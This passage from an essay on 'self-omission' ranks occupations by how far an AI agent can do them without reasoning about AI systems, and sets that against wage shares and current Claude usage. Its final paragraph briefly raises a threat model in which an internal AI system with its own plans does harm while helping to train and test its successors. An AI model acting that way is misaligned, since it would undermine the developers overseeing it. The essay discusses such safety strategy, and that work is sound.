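The positions depend on the assumptions about interfaces, time and colleagues. Changing one at a time gives the following.

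| Kind of work | As graded | Fixed interface | Jobs lasting days | AI colleagues and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | 1 | 1–6 | 1 | 1 |
| Molecular design | 2–6 | 1–6 | 3–9 | 2–4 |
| Mechanical design | 2–6 | 1–6 | 3–9 | 2–4 |
| Scientific data analysis | 2–6 | 1–6 | 3–9 | 2–4 |
| Accounting | 2–6 | 1–6 | 3–9 | 5–6 |
| Law | 2–6 | 1–6 | 3–9 | 7–9 |
| Chip design | 7–9 | 7–10 | 10–11 | 5–6 |
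| Financial analysis | 7–9 | 7–10 | 10–11 | 7–9 |
| Customer service | 7–9 | 7–10 | 2 | 7–9 |
| Software development | 10–11 | 7–10 | 3–9 | 10 |
| Management | 10–11 | 11 | 3–9 | 11–14 |
| Cloud operations | 12 | 12–13 | 12 | 11–14 |
| Cybersecurity | 13–14 | 14 | 13–14 | 11–14 |
| AI research | 13–14 | 12–13 | 13–14 | 11–14 |

With a fixed interface, software passes the agent one problem at a time and takes back one answer. This improves the setting grade by one step for most kinds of work. Accounting, law and the three scientific and engineering jobs then do as well as mathematics. The agent can check a contract or classify 500 invoices without dealing with permissions.

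A fixed interface doesn't help an agent avoid self-reference in management, because much of a manager's work is finding out what the problem is. GDPval gives some idea of how much a model depends on having the problem defined for it. Its tasks already resemble a fixed interface, in which the model receives a precise request and files and returns a finished product. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Later models may do better, but somebody still has to notice that the data is missing. A fixed interface doesn't help in cloud operations or cybersecurity either, because an agent there has to see the effects of its actions.

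The second test assumes that jobs last days. It worsens the setting grade by one step wherever it was "none" or "small loss", because an agent then has to divide up its budget, keep notes and recognise its own earlier work. Customer service keeps its grade and rises to second place, because most conversations are over in minutes however long the working day is. Software development and management also rise, but only because molecular design, accounting and others fall to their level.

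Many valuable tasks are long. The median GDPval task takes a professional four hours, and a quarter of the tasks take at least eight. The longest takes 605 hours, or about 15 working weeks. An agent may need far less time, so these figures don't show how many of the tasks would take one days.

In the third test, AI agents become ordinary colleagues and customers in every trade. This changes the subject of work that involves negotiating with other agents or supervising them, because an agent doing that work benefits from knowing how such systems behave. It doesn't change the subject of chemistry, since molecules are the same whoever the chemist's colleagues are. The subject grade becomes "small loss" for accounting, where invoices arrive in a set form, and "large loss" for law, finance, customer service, software development and cloud operations.

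Management changes the most. If most of a manager's staff are AI agents, the manager needs to know how they fail, so management's subject grade goes from "none" to "not removable". This puts management level with AI research, although its wage bill is more than 80 times as large.

Anthropic already works somewhat like this. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents working interactively with employees put in six times as many hours as the employees did. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees now spend time building tools to keep track of agents, so departments that do no AI research are also doing work about AI systems.

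The change also reaches the kinds of work near the top of the ranking. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, contracts processed per legal employee at Anthropic rose 3.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026, and invoices per accounts payable employee rose 1.4 times. Anthropic builds the agents and has strong reasons to use them, so most companies are probably years behind it, and some kinds of work may never change in this way.

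The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. If the grades counted as 0, 1, 2 and 3 points and were added, software development and management would tie with chip design, finance and customer service in the first column. Mathematics would still be first, and cybersecurity and AI research last. The two ends of the ranking are therefore more reliable than the middle.

### Most wages are for work that isn't about AI

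Cloud operations, cybersecurity and AI research together pay about $64 billion a year, or 0.6% of all US wages. Excluding every computer and mathematical occupation, which is far more than necessary, would raise the total to $632 billion, or 5.8%. By this measure, self-omission seems to rule out only a small share of paid work. A developer could build systems for accounting, law, engineering and science and leave cloud operations, cybersecurity and AI research to others.

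The percentages somewhat overstate the case, because much of the $10.85 trillion pays for work no software agent can do. Construction and extraction workers alone earn more than $400 billion. A fairer comparison is the $3 trillion that workers in GDPval's mostly digital occupations earn, and $64 billion is still only about 2% of that.

A more serious objection is that wages undervalue AI research, because the models it produces are used in every other kind of work in the table. If better models made GDPval's occupations 1% more productive, the gain would be worth about $30 billion a year, five times the total wages of all US computer research scientists. A developer that stops using AI for AI research also gives up some future progress in AI for accounting and law. Competitors that keep using AI this way may soon sell better systems for both.

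### Most current use is closer to software

The Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) sorts conversations with Claude by the occupation that normally does the task. In the latest edition, from June 2026, computer and mathematical work makes up roughly 30% of use, although these occupations account for only 3.4% of US jobs in the official figures. Management, by contrast, makes up 4% of sessions but 7% of jobs and, by the same wage calculation as before, 15% of wages.

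The Index doesn't measure spending by occupation, but it does count tokens, which are a rough guide to cost. Among work conversations in Claude's chat and office products, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth. If software conversations were 30% of use and each took three times as many tokens as any other conversation, they would use 56% of all tokens. This is only an illustration, since a small fix takes far fewer tokens than a new app. Software users also choose expensive models more often. Opus, then Anthropic's most capable widely used class of model, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and office conversations.

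A developer who gave up software would therefore lose a large part of today's market. But these figures come from one company, and Claude is particularly popular with programmers, so another developer might lose less.

Use is also spreading to other work. In the March edition, Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations in its chat product in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Part of this decline came from coding moving to other products. But companies already run many customer service tasks automatically through Anthropic's API, and the shares of sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled over the same three months.

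### What a developer would give up

The two readings differ less than 0.6% and 30% suggest, because they measure different sets of work. The 30% includes ordinary programming, most of which an agent can do with a small loss. If a third of that 30% were cloud operations, cybersecurity and AI research, a developer who gave up only these would lose 10% of current use. The Index doesn't report the true share. Some of the programming is about AI, since designing AI agents is among the Claude Code activities that grow most at weekends.

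The developer's best choice depends partly on how soon it needs customers. A company that must earn money this year would find it hard to refuse programming work, and could offer an agent that writes and tests code on a copy but never installs it. One that can wait might start with accounting or engineering, where wages are high compared with current use of AI. It would be betting that these fields adopt AI before agents become so common there that the work is partly about AI too.

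Some developers might keep two systems, a self-omitting one for customers and an ordinary one for their own AI research. These developers would avoid falling behind, and customers in law or engineering would get whatever safety self-omission offers. But the ordinary system would help train and test its successors, where a system with plans of its own could do the most harm, and self-omission would not protect the developer from it.
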